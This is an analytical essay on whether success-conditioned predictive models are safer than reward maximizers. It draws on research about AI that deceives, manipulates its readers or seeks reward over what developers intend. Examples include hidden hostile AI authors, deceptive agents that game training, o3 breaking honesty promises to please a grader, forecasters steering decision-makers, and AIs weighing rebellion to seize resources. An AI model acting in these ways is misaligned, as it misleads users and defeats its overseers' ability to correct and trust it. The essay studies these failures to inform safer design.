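The odds are now 10 to 1 that an AI wrote the document. The next table varies the difficulty of the request but keeps the AI's success rate at one in ten. The last column gives the ceiling set by the base success rate.

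| Human documents that meet the request | How many times likelier from an AI | Share of successes by an AI | Most that any behaviour can grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 0.1% | 10 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 9% | 910 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 5,000 times |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 91% | 9,100 times |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 99% | 9,900 times |

The ceiling holds in every row. For example, when one human document in 100,000 meets the request, AI authorship becomes 910 times as common, well below the ceiling of 9,100. But at 1,001 times as common, AI authorship would already account for every document, so the ceilings in the last three rows rule out nothing. The prior limits how much more common a bad explanation can become, but this gives little reassurance when that explanation is the most likely way to succeed.

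Suppose one in ten of the AI authors is hostile. If hostile AIs met the request as often as other AIs, they would write about 9% of the successful documents in the original example. However, a hostile AI might foresee that people will ask predictive models for this kind of result, and publish a document designed to mislead anyone who acts on it. If hostile AIs always met the request, while other AIs met it one time in ten, hostile AIs would write half of the successful documents, other AIs 45%, and people 5%.

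Hubinger and colleagues fear that someone will ask a model for a complete solution to AI alignment and get its best guess at what a malign superintelligence would write to manipulate readers. This could happen even if no such AI exists and none of its writing is in the training data, as long as the model assigns some probability to its existence. The output could be dangerous even if the model isn't superintelligent, just as it would be unwise to trust a person doing their best to imitate a malign superintelligence. The method may also be safe only when people least need it, because predictions of a future that contains AI are dangerous if that AI is likely to be hostile.

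The logic is sound, but the conclusion depends heavily on the numbers. If the model's prior odds against a capable AI author were a billion to one instead of 1,000 to 1, the same request would imply a one in 100,000 chance that such an AI was the author. Hubinger and colleagues didn't measure these odds for any real model.

### Making a human author more likely

The simplest remedy is to ask for less. In the table, the AI's share falls from 91% to 9% when the request is one that people meet once in 1,000 documents instead of once in 100,000. Hubinger and colleagues suggest trying increasingly difficult requests and stopping when the quality of the results stops improving. Harder requests after that point add risk without benefit, because the model can't do any better.

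This is a specific form of Jermyn's trade-off between power and safety, and it limits what the approach can achieve. Hubinger and colleagues put the limit at roughly what a group of highly capable people could do under perfect conditions in, say, five years. If the requested success is beyond any conceivable group of people, the model will almost certainly predict that an AI produced it.

A user can also add evidence that a person wrote the text. If developers label their training documents with true dates and web addresses, the user can ask for a page from a particular site on a particular day. Suppose a piece of evidence accompanies half of the human documents but only one in 200 of the AI documents. Including it multiplies the odds of a human author by 100, so odds of 10 to 1 for an AI become 10 to 1 for a human.

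This fails if a hostile AI can fake the evidence. In the example where hostile AIs write half of the successful documents, evidence they could always fake would raise their share to about 95%, because it would exclude nearly all the other AIs and half of the people but none of the hostile AIs.

*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, a post by a researcher Hubinger mentored, turns this into a rule. It assumes that a manipulative AI could arrange events to meet any condition. Conditioning on an event that would occur naturally with probability $x$ then multiplies the odds of a hidden manipulative AI by $1/x$. If those odds start at one to a million, a one-in-a-thousand condition raises them to one to a thousand, and a one-in-a-million condition makes them even.

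The post concludes that nobody should impose a condition whose probability is below the prior odds of a manipulative AI multiplied by the odds that the best alternative plan succeeds. If the alternative has a 10% chance of success, or odds of 1 to 9, the limit is about one in nine million. This limit is extremely permissive, because a user who went that far would get a manipulative output 90% of the time and do no better than the alternative. The post warns that going near the limit would require extraordinary confidence in the estimates.

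Splitting a task into separate requests can make the success that each one conditions on more likely. Suppose the odds of a hidden AI start at 1 to 100, and a task has two independent steps, each of which people would complete one time in ten. People would complete the whole task only one time in 100, so if it is requested all at once, half of the outputs would be manipulative. If the steps are requested separately, each answer has a 91% chance of being safe, and both have an 83% chance if the risks are independent. However, Hubinger and colleagues warn against feeding one answer into the next request. A year's worth of research is very unlikely to appear overnight, so conditioning on it would bring back the risk that splitting was meant to avoid.

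Another option is to avoid predicting worlds that contain powerful AI. A user could ask only about the near future, or condition on something that would slow AI down, such as the destruction of chip factories or even a nuclear war that enough safety researchers survive. Nobody has to want this, because the model only predicts what people would write if such events happened. But if a great discovery has to come soon, it is less likely to be the work of humans, and no future event can remove a hostile AI that is already hidden. Developers could reduce that risk by training only on older data and asking for predictions only up to the present, but the model would then know less.

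Keeping AI out of the predicted world also helps prevent self-fulfilling predictions. If traders act on a model's forecasts, a forecast of falling prices can cause the sell-off that makes it accurate. A model that took its own influence into account might favour forecasts that make themselves true. The most predictable futures aren't necessarily good, since a future in which people have died is easier to predict than one in which they are alive.

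### Whether prediction is an easier goal to instil

All of these remedies assume the system really is a predictor. Hubinger and colleagues think training is more likely to produce a predictor than a system that genuinely pursues a more complicated goal. The alternative they fear most is a deceptive agent, which has a long-term goal of its own and performs well in training only so that training won't change it.

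Their argument assumes that training favours simple solutions and that every good solution includes a detailed model of the world. A deceptive agent then needs only a simple goal, such as gaining power, because it can work out what its trainers want as it goes along. A system that really aims to satisfy human preferences needs more information, because it has to store those preferences or a description of where to find them in its world model. But prediction is also a simple goal, since nearly all the difficulty of predicting text lies in modelling the world, so a deceptive agent has little simplicity advantage over a predictor.

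Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a large body of text, may also make a deceptive agent less likely. Such an agent needs to plan ahead and to know that it is an AI in training, but pretraining doesn't directly reward planning ahead, and a model gains little from that knowledge at that stage.

Hubinger and colleagues also raise several objections to their own case. A predictor needs a representation of how the world produces its data, as well as the goal of predicting them. The simplest version would consider every possible source, including simulations that a future AI might run to influence its predictions. Excluding those simulations takes extra information, and a deceptive agent might then be the simpler solution again. A model also needs machinery for long-term planning to predict people who plan, and later training could repurpose that machinery. Developers can't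 directly check predictions about worlds that don't exist, so a deceptive agent would have plenty of freedom to mislead them.

Reinforcement learning weakens Hubinger and colleagues' argument further, so it holds better for a freshly pretrained model than for the assistants people use. A prompt gives the model its condition, but a fine-tuned model has to store the condition internally. Storing a full description of a helpful assistant might take more information than storing a simple goal and working out what will earn reward. Hubinger and colleagues consider it plausible but uncertain that fine-tuning from human feedback still produces a conditioned predictor, which they call the RLHF conditioning hypothesis.

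### What has changed since 2023

AI now writes much of the text that models learn to predict. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million web pages in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* and estimated that about 24% of the pages a crawler could reach in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was near zero before 2022 and is now rising by about eight percentage points a year. The odds that an ordinary web page has a purely human author are therefore about 3 to 1, far below the 1,000 to 1 in the example.

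AI-written text makes "an AI wrote this" a routine inference for a simulator. Most of that text presumably comes from ordinary chatbots, which have no special ability to produce extraordinary results, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of all authors are hostile superintelligences.

One way to make a simulator more likely to predict a human author is to condition on where or when the text was published. AI text appears on 11.6% of pages on the web's most central sites and 27.5% of pages on the least central, so conditioning on a most central site rather than a least central one improves the odds of a human author only about threefold. Conditioning on a date before 2022 improves them much more. Another remedy is to remove AI text from the training data, but this is difficult. One detector that Visokay and colleagues tested caught only 15% of the AI text in a set of non-English examples. As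 Hubinger and colleagues pointed out, if any AI text remains, a model that never predicts an AI author can't fit its data.

Developers have also moved away from the advice to predict only people. In *the persona selection model*, a 2026 post, Anthropic researchers write that one of the first things a model learns after pretraining is that the Assistant, the character it plays for users, is an AI. The model can then draw on fiction about AI when it plays the Assistant. When the researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example of a dangerous AI's goal. They thought it extremely unlikely that any of Claude's later training had encouraged this goal.

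Their remedy is to give the model better AI characters to imitate, by adding stories and descriptions of AIs that behave well. They cite a 2026 study by Tice and colleagues, who found that the finished assistant behaved worse when the pretraining data contained more descriptions of bad AI behaviour, and better when it contained more descriptions of good behaviour. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) provides similar evidence. It put a written set of principles in the pretraining data and left every example that cited certain principles out of later training, yet the finished assistant still cited them. However, the approach reduced misbehaviour only when the later training data matched the character from pretraining. Giving the model better characters to imitate resembles one of Hubinger and colleagues' backup remedies, which was to condition on worlds where any AI author is likely to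 be well-behaved.

### Whether trained assistants still behave as simulators

*The persona selection model* argues that models still infer an author, even from the examples that developers use to train them as assistants. Each example is evidence about what sort of character would respond that way. Researchers who fine-tuned a model to put security flaws in code found that it also began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. This wider effect disappeared when the training prompts asked for insecure code, presumably because writing such code no longer suggested a malicious author. Another model, trained to use outdated names for birds, answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century.

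A commenter objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result equally well, since careless programmers write far more insecure code than malicious ones. One of the post's authors replied that what matters is the change from the original model. For example, if one programmer in 1,000 is malicious, and malicious programmers are ten times as likely to write such code, seeing it raises the probability of malice about tenfold, though only to about 1%.

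If this account is right, developers who filter answers for success also influence what kind of character the model infers wrote them. If some answers pass a faulty test by cheating, training on them would teach the model how to cheat. It would also give the model evidence that the Assistant is the sort of character who cheats, which could affect the model's behaviour on unrelated tasks.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) identified, early in pretraining, patterns of network activity that correspond to character traits, and used them to strengthen or weaken those traits in the fully trained assistant. Later training therefore seems to adjust characters that already exist, although the experiment doesn't rule out that it also adds something new.

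A coin-flip test shows that post-training can change what a model predicts. Anthropic researchers wrote a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between an easy probability problem and a plan to poison a city's water supply. They cut the message off just before the result and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue it. Its continuation gave the result that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the same model before post-training typically gave each result a probability of about 50%.

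A pure predictor would have no reason to expect a coin to land the way the Assistant prefers. This result looks like a small case of optimism about luck, even though nobody had asked the model for a success. The researchers suggest that the Assistant's preferences may affect everything the model writes, but they don't rule out that the network has its own preferences.

Reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, now a standard part of training, can make models less responsive to the characters they are asked to play. *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) had two models solve mathematics problems in the character of a kindergartener. A language model judged a small Llama model more childlike in 50% of comparisons, and a much larger Qwen model that had received this kind of training more childlike in 33%.

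Conditioning on correct answers would have a similar effect, so this isn't necessarily evidence against the simulator view. In Oh and colleagues' analysis, strong training of this kind multiplies the prior probability of each style of reasoning by the chance that it leads to a correct answer. Suppose a prompt gives a child's style 90% probability and an expert's style 10%, and the child's style solves 10% of problems while the expert's solves 80%. The expert's share of the correct answers is 0.08 out of 0.17, or 47%, so the model uses the child's style less often because that style was unlikely to succeed.

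Oh and colleagues also trained one model in several ways and tested how consistently it stayed in character. Its score fell from 3.19 to 3.06 after reinforcement learning and to 2.53 after ordinary fine-tuning on correct solutions. Reinforcement learning with a variety of characters in the prompts raised the score to 3.41. The loss of role-playing ability therefore seems to depend on the training setup as well as on whether developers use reinforcement learning.

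The effect of much heavier reinforcement learning is less clear. The Anthropic researchers had the impression that their theory predicted behaviour at least as well in 2025 as before, although developers greatly expanded post-training that year. A commenter on *the persona selection model* expected further training to distort the Assistant until it no longer resembled any character from pretraining.

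*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tests this more directly. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They used invented documents to teach each version that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader rewarded.

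This suggests that careful prompting may not be enough, though it doesn't prove that the model has stopped being a simulator, since a simulated character could also want to please a grader. Hubinger and colleagues propose remedies that work by changing which author the model predicts. If training has instead produced an agent that pursues reward, they see no reason to think a different condition would stop it.

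## Which design is safer when both are equally useful

A system that hardly changes anything is usually safe, but this is weak evidence that its design is safe. In the airport example, the success-conditioned predictor raised the share of drivers who arrive on time only from 75.5% to 76.6%. A fair comparison requires measuring how much danger each design adds for the same amount of useful work.

The maximizer can match the predictor's result by choosing the coast road on one trip in 13, while people drive as before on the rest. This raises the coast road's share of trips from 5% to 12%, whereas the predictor raises it only to 6%, so the predictor disturbs familiar behaviour less. More generally, Russo's theorem implies that for any single choice, the exactly conditioned policy has the smallest chi-squared divergence from the prior of all policies that reach its success rate.

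The answer changes if we measure distance by KL divergence, because a maximizer with a KL penalty has the smallest KL divergence of any policy with the same average reward. In the table below, both systems reach the same average score. Each action has a fixed score, and the scores are normally distributed under the prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| | Condition on the top 10% | Maximizer with a KL penalty |
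|---|---|---|
| Average score | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| KL divergence from the prior | 2.3 nats | 1.5 nats |
| Growth of a harmful action that scores 1.4 | 10 times | 2.5 times |
| Growth of harmful actions in the top 1 in 10,000 scores | 10 times | 250 times |

The penalised maximizer is safer if harmful actions score only moderately well, and the predictor is safer if harmful actions get the highest scores. Safety researchers mostly worry about the second case, because an action that exploits a flaw in the measure can score far above any action that does the task as intended.

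Neither design offers much protection when good results require unusual behaviour. To get 89% of drivers to the airport on time, any system has to send at least 90% of them down the coast road, because no other road is more than 80% reliable. A predictor that reached this level through repeated conditioning would have almost the same policy as the maximizer.

### Whether conditioning stays tied to the real world

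The best-known exchange on this question, in early 2023, was about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's ratings to train a model toward outputs they would rate highly. Arun Jose, an alignment researcher who writes as Jozdien, argued that conditioning a predictive model is safer because its outputs resemble things that could turn up in our world, and a condition only selects among them. Jose expected this to be fairly safe unless the condition was extremely powerful.

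Jose argued that RLHF changes what the model treats as likely through internal concepts that people don't understand well. Training a model to be less toxic might alter its predictions on subjects that seem unrelated to toxicity. Jose also worried that RLHF makes a model concentrate on imitating goal-directed characters, who tend to want to preserve themselves.

One commenter pointed out that the Anthropic study behind this second worry found much the same behaviour in large models without RLHF. Jose replied that larger models are also better at imitating goal-directed characters, so both results could have the same cause. Marks argued that if developers use success conditioning by labelling a model's best outputs "GOOD" and then asking for more with that label, they will probably get the work of capable, goal-directed characters, because those characters produced the best outputs.

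Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017, thought RLHF was probably no less safe than imitation or conditioning at the same level of usefulness. He called the question complicated, suspected that the differences were small, and wanted experiments to settle it. He also argued that almost all the changes Jose described come from fine-tuning on examples written by people, which is a kind of prediction. Another commenter added that a well-known demonstration of lost variety had used a model trained this way, without RLHF. Christiano could not see why predicting people who demonstrate good answers in a laboratory, instead of text from the internet, would make a model less safe, and said that the idea felt like "magical thinking".

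Christiano thought conditioning was far less safe than predicting demonstrations when the user asks which action leads to a given consequence, or asks for text written by a future AI. If such requests did make a model more capable, he expected them to bring almost all the difficulties of RLHF.

The $1/r$ ceiling on conditioning, where $r$ is the base success rate, suggests that each of them is partly right. Predicting a demonstration requires no success condition, so the model follows its prior. Asking which action leads to a consequence is success conditioning, and the ceiling rises as the consequence becomes rarer. Jose's exception for extremely powerful conditions therefore covers many of the requests people would find most useful.

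Another commenter thought a conditioned predictor has extra protection because it can describe a deceptive character without having deceptive goals of its own. Suppose developers train a model to score as truthful on a tool that reads its internal activity, then train a second model to reproduce only the first model's answers. The two would give identical answers, but the commenter expected the first to score as more truthful because its training had shaped its internal activity to score well on the tool. Pure predictors should be easier to inspect because nothing in their training rewards them for misleading an inspector.

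Christiano replied that developers know what they trained each kind of model to do, but not what either kind is trying to do. That seems right. The commenter's argument is plausible for a network that really is a predictor, but it can't establish that a given network is one.

Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, had sided with conditioning shortly before this exchange, but only for language models. Steiner described training a model on texts that each begin with a human rating, then prompting it with a high rating. Such a model still produces varied answers, whereas RLHF tends to remove any variation that affects the score. Asking for a rating that people regularly achieve should also exploit the raters' mistakes less than asking for the highest possible score. However, the model has to solve a much harder learning problem, so it usually performs worse.

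Steiner did not think the case was clear for agents that act in the world, where varied, typical behaviour is less valuable. Steiner thought the danger lay in the highest-scoring policies themselves, whichever method finds them. Steiner also expected researchers to address many of the shared problems by letting people give feedback on how a model should generalize. This suits RLHF better because it means deliberately departing from the process that generated the training data.

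### Writing text that someone checks

When a person or program checks a text before anyone uses it, luck usually plays little part, and the main danger is bad text that passes the check. Suppose 20% of a model's ordinary answers are correct, 1% have errors the checker misses, and the checker catches the rest. Conditioning on a pass gives 20 correct answers for every wrong one, so about 95% of the accepted answers are correct.

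A maximizer with a KL penalty keeps the same ratio of 20 to 1 among the answers that pass, because they all earn the same reward. A plain maximizer's objective doesn't favor correct answers over convincing errors. If the checker gives marks instead of a simple pass, and convincing errors score slightly higher, the plain maximizer will produce only convincing errors. Christiano agreed that RLHF carries a version of this danger, since it will probably lead models to seek high ratings even by manipulating the people who give them.

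Variety also makes a predictor more useful when answers are easy to check. Suppose each of its draft proofs has an independent 40% chance of being correct, and the checker can reliably recognize a correct proof. Five drafts will include at least one correct proof 92% of the time. A maximizer that always writes the same draft, with a 60% chance of being correct, still has a 60% chance after five attempts.

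Conditioning therefore looks safer for this use, as long as people sometimes succeed at what the user asks for. If the request is much harder than that, the model may infer that an AI wrote the text, and a check designed to catch honest mistakes may miss deliberate deception.

### Acting step by step in an uncertain world

When chance affects the outcome, the main failure of exact success conditioning is gambling. When the driver asked to arrive half an hour early, the predictor was on time less often than the drivers it learned from. Plain imitation would have been more useful and more familiar, so the predictor has no advantage here at equal usefulness.

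Conditioning again after every step adds a second failure: the system always resorts to extreme behaviour when nothing else works. The delivery van took the pavement every time a tree blocked the road, about 10,000 times in a million trips. If one pavement trip in 20 injures someone, the van causes 500 injuries to make 10,000 extra deliveries. Any design that delivers every parcel would do the same. A measure of usefulness therefore has to include the harm done in succeeding, or the comparison will favour systems that ignore it.

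A maximizer handles both problems better if its return includes those harms. It averages over luck before it chooses, and it turns back at the tree once the expected harm outweighs the value of a delivery. Its main failure is exploiting errors in its reward or in its estimates of what each action achieves. A KL penalty partly limits this, as does a method such as ESPER, which averages over luck and then imitates the recorded behaviour that did well on average.

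For agents of this kind, a penalised maximizer seems a better starting point than exact success conditioning if designers can list the main costs. The choice is harder if they can't, because a maximizer ignores every cost that its reward leaves out, while the $1/r$ ceiling still limits unforeseen harms from a predictor that makes a single choice or commits to one policy at the start.

### Forecasting for a person who decides

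A predictor's output shouldn't be biased toward good luck if nobody asks it to produce a success. The driver could instead ask how likely each road is to get them to the airport on time, and then choose the road themselves. The answer for the level crossing would be 60%, however fast its best trips were.

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a system of this sort called Scientist AI. It is meant to understand the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to explain what it observes, another would use those theories to answer questions, and both would track their uncertainty. The system could also estimate whether another AI's proposed action would cause harm, so that people could block dangerous actions.

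The main failure for this use is a forecaster that steers the person it advises. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted chance of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the chance of death is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. A forecast of 90% would be badly wrong because it would trigger the extra care. The forecast with the best expected score is exactly 70%, so these patients get no extra care and 90% of them die.

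The unit could ask for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without, but this rewards false forecasts. Suppose the forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Accurate forecasts then average −0.33 if the unit withholds the extra care and −0.50 if the unit provides it, because a 90% death rate is easier to predict than a 20% one. A forecaster that maximizes its score will therefore predict a higher death rate with the extra care than without it, so that the unit withholds it.

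Earlier researchers had proved that no scoring rule for a single forecaster avoids this problem if the rule treats all outcomes alike and the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best. Hudson avoids it by using at least two forecasters and scoring each one against the others:

$$S_i = s(p_i, q) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} s(p_j, q)$$

Here $s$ is an ordinary accuracy score, $p_i$ is forecaster $i$'s prediction for the chosen action, $q$ is the true distribution of outcomes, and $n$ is the number of forecasters. If all the forecasters make the same prediction, steering the unit toward a more predictable outcome raises their accuracy scores equally, so no forecaster gains an advantage over the others.

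In one version, the decision-maker acts on the most favourable forecast for each action. Suppose one forecaster falsely predicts that 95% of patients will die with the extra care, while another honestly predicts 20%. The unit acts on the honest forecast and provides the care, and the dishonest forecaster ends up about 1.9 points behind on average. A forecaster that makes a bad action look good also loses, because the unit takes the action and observes the result.

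Hudson proves that if all the forecasters know the true odds, the decision-maker takes the best action in every equilibrium, where no forecaster can gain by changing only its own forecasts. Only this kind of zero-sum scoring can achieve this without someone first specifying how good each outcome is. The decision-maker can also search a long list of actions by repeatedly discarding half of those left, so a million actions would take about 20 comparisons.

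In a simulation with eight actions and eight possible outcomes, Hudson let ordinary training take account of how forecasts affect the decision. The models became accurate about the chosen actions by steering the decision-maker toward predictable ones. Their accuracy across all the actions dropped sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. With zero-sum training, accuracy across all the actions and the decision-maker's results both kept rising. Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned to manipulate.

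This evidence is promising but limited. The simulation is very simple. The main proofs assume that forecasters have the same information, although zero-sum training still worked when the forecasts differed slightly. The basic scheme also gives forecasters little reason to be accurate about actions that nobody takes, and it wouldn't restrain a system with goals other than its score.

An expected-return maximizer could choose the treatment itself and be rewarded for the result. It would then have no reason to mislead the unit about the odds. But someone would have to specify how good every outcome is, and the maximizer would exploit any mistake in that specification. People given honest forecasts can instead choose the treatment themselves, using values they have never written down.

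They still face a version of the optimizer's curse, since the best-looking of many forecasts is likely to be too favourable. Forecasting is also much less useful for work with thousands of quick decisions, because a person can't consider each one. But when a person has time to decide, forecasting seems safer than letting either a success-conditioned predictor or a maximizer act.

### Training repeatedly on successes

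The two designs are almost the same when developers keep training the predictor on fresh successes, because each small update is then a step of REINFORCE. Research on models trained by reinforcement learning is therefore relevant to predictors that improve this way.

One risk is that training also spreads habits that merely accompany success. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how the average level of a trait changes under natural selection. Let $s(a)$ measure how strongly output $a$ shows a trait, and let $\omega(a)$ be the output's new probability divided by its old one. For traits that depend only on the output, the average level changes by

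$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

The same equation applies to success conditioning, with $\omega(a) = P(\text{success} \mid a)/r$. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and it flatters the user in 30% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, or 20% overall. Training only on the correct answers raises the flattery rate to 30%, even though flattery never made an answer correct.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model learning to answer multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a hint, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When at least half of the training hints were right, the model followed almost every wrong hint in later tests, and the equation closely matched this change. But following hints was a good strategy during training, because a hint that is right half the time beats guessing among four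 options. The experiment therefore shows the model learning a useful shortcut as well as a habit spreading by association.

Developers may be able to predict some of these changes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that the best forecast of a behaviour combined how common it was before reinforcement learning with how much advantage the reward gave it. Predictions from a related formula, with one constant fitted on a single run, had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains in each part of the reward across 318 training runs. A low starting rate therefore offers limited reassurance, because a behaviour can still become common if the reward gives it a large enough advantage.

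Safety researchers worry most about reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader wants and acts on that. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes it from reward hacking, which even a simple game-playing program can do without any concept of a grader. A reward-seeking model might do what its designers want, but for the wrong reason. For example, it might decide not to cheat on a coding test because it expects the grader to notice.

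In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark and colleagues followed o3 through reinforcement learning without safety training. They also tested whether the model would keep a promise to be honest when it could finish its task only by breaking that promise. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time after reading invented documents in which the grader rewarded finished tasks, compared with 9% after reading documents in which the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%.

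Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions also sided more with the grader's preferences on style, while their choices between other authorities changed comparatively little. A separate model trained to cheat on tests shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

This kind of failure is hard to remove through training. A model that optimizes for its grader's approval and one that optimizes for what its developers intend will behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. They may behave very differently when the grader is wrong or absent, which is when developers most need good behaviour.

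The effect may not be universal. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried and failed to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. This was a single attempt on one model, but it counts against any claim that all such training produces reward-seekers.

The results may differ because of how varied the training was. *Physics of RL* gives a simplified mathematical model in which more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to take over, even when it starts out very rare. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make traits more common.

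An invented example shows why varied training could favour reward-seeking. Suppose a model has a useful habit for each training environment, and reward-seeking starts with a millionth of the weight of any one habit. Each update increases the weight of whatever worked by 10%. Reward-seeking works in every environment, so 200 updates multiply its weight by about 190 million. If all 200 updates come from one environment, the habit for that environment grows just as fast and keeps a million times the weight of reward-seeking. If the updates are split evenly among ten environments, each habit gets only 20 and grows less than sevenfold. Reward-seeking then has about 97% of the weight in every environment.

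The same arithmetic would favour any strategy that works everywhere, including sincerely trying to do what users want. Reward-seeking does better than sincere helpfulness whenever graders reward something other than what users want, so the quality of the graders matters as much as the variety of training.

A single round of success conditioning protects against very rare behaviours, because the $1/r$ ceiling keeps them rare unless success is also very rare. Hundreds of rounds remove that protection, whether developers call the process filtering or reinforcement learning. For this use, a maximizer with a KL penalty measured from the original model may therefore be safer than a so-called predictor with no such penalty.

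### Maximizers that dislike risk

Designers could also keep the maximizer but make it risk-averse. Forethought, a research organization, has proposed giving AIs diminishing marginal utility in resources, so that each extra unit is worth less to them than the one before. A misaligned AI might then prefer a small, guaranteed payment for cooperating to a risky attempt to seize far more.

Suppose an AI's utility from $x$ units of resources is $x/(x+1)$, which never reaches 1. A guaranteed payment of 3 units has a utility of 0.75. A rebellion with a 50% chance of winning a million units, and otherwise nothing, has an expected utility of just under 0.5, so the AI takes the payment. A maximizer that values every unit equally would rebel, because rebelling yields 500,000 units on average.

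According to the paper, the proposal keeps the usual framework of maximizing expected utility, unlike quantilizers. The paper also describes training a quantilizer as an open problem, although sampling from a trusted model and keeping the best answers approximates one for text.

Forethought's authors accept that risk aversion won't restrain an AI that is almost certain to succeed. In their example, the AI rebels once its chance of winning rises above 75%. A commenter worried that the only rebellions left would be ones that nobody could stop, so people would lose the warning that a failed attempt provides. One author replied that an AI could instead accept payment for convincing evidence that it or other AIs were misaligned, which would warn people without the damage.

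Risk aversion also doesn't stop a maximizer from exploiting a flawed measure of success when the exploit works reliably. If parking at a nearby hotel always registers as an arrival at the airport, a risk-averse maximizer will park there just as readily as any other maximizer.

Designers can give a success-conditioned predictor the same attitude to risk, because the rule for labelling successes works as a utility function. If a run with return $x$ counts as a success with probability $x/(x+1)$, accepting the payment succeeds 75% of the time and rebelling about 50%. A predictor whose prior includes one rebellion in a million runs would then rebel less than once in a million runs. But if the designers asked for a return of at least 1,000, only rebellion could succeed, so the predictor would rebel every time.
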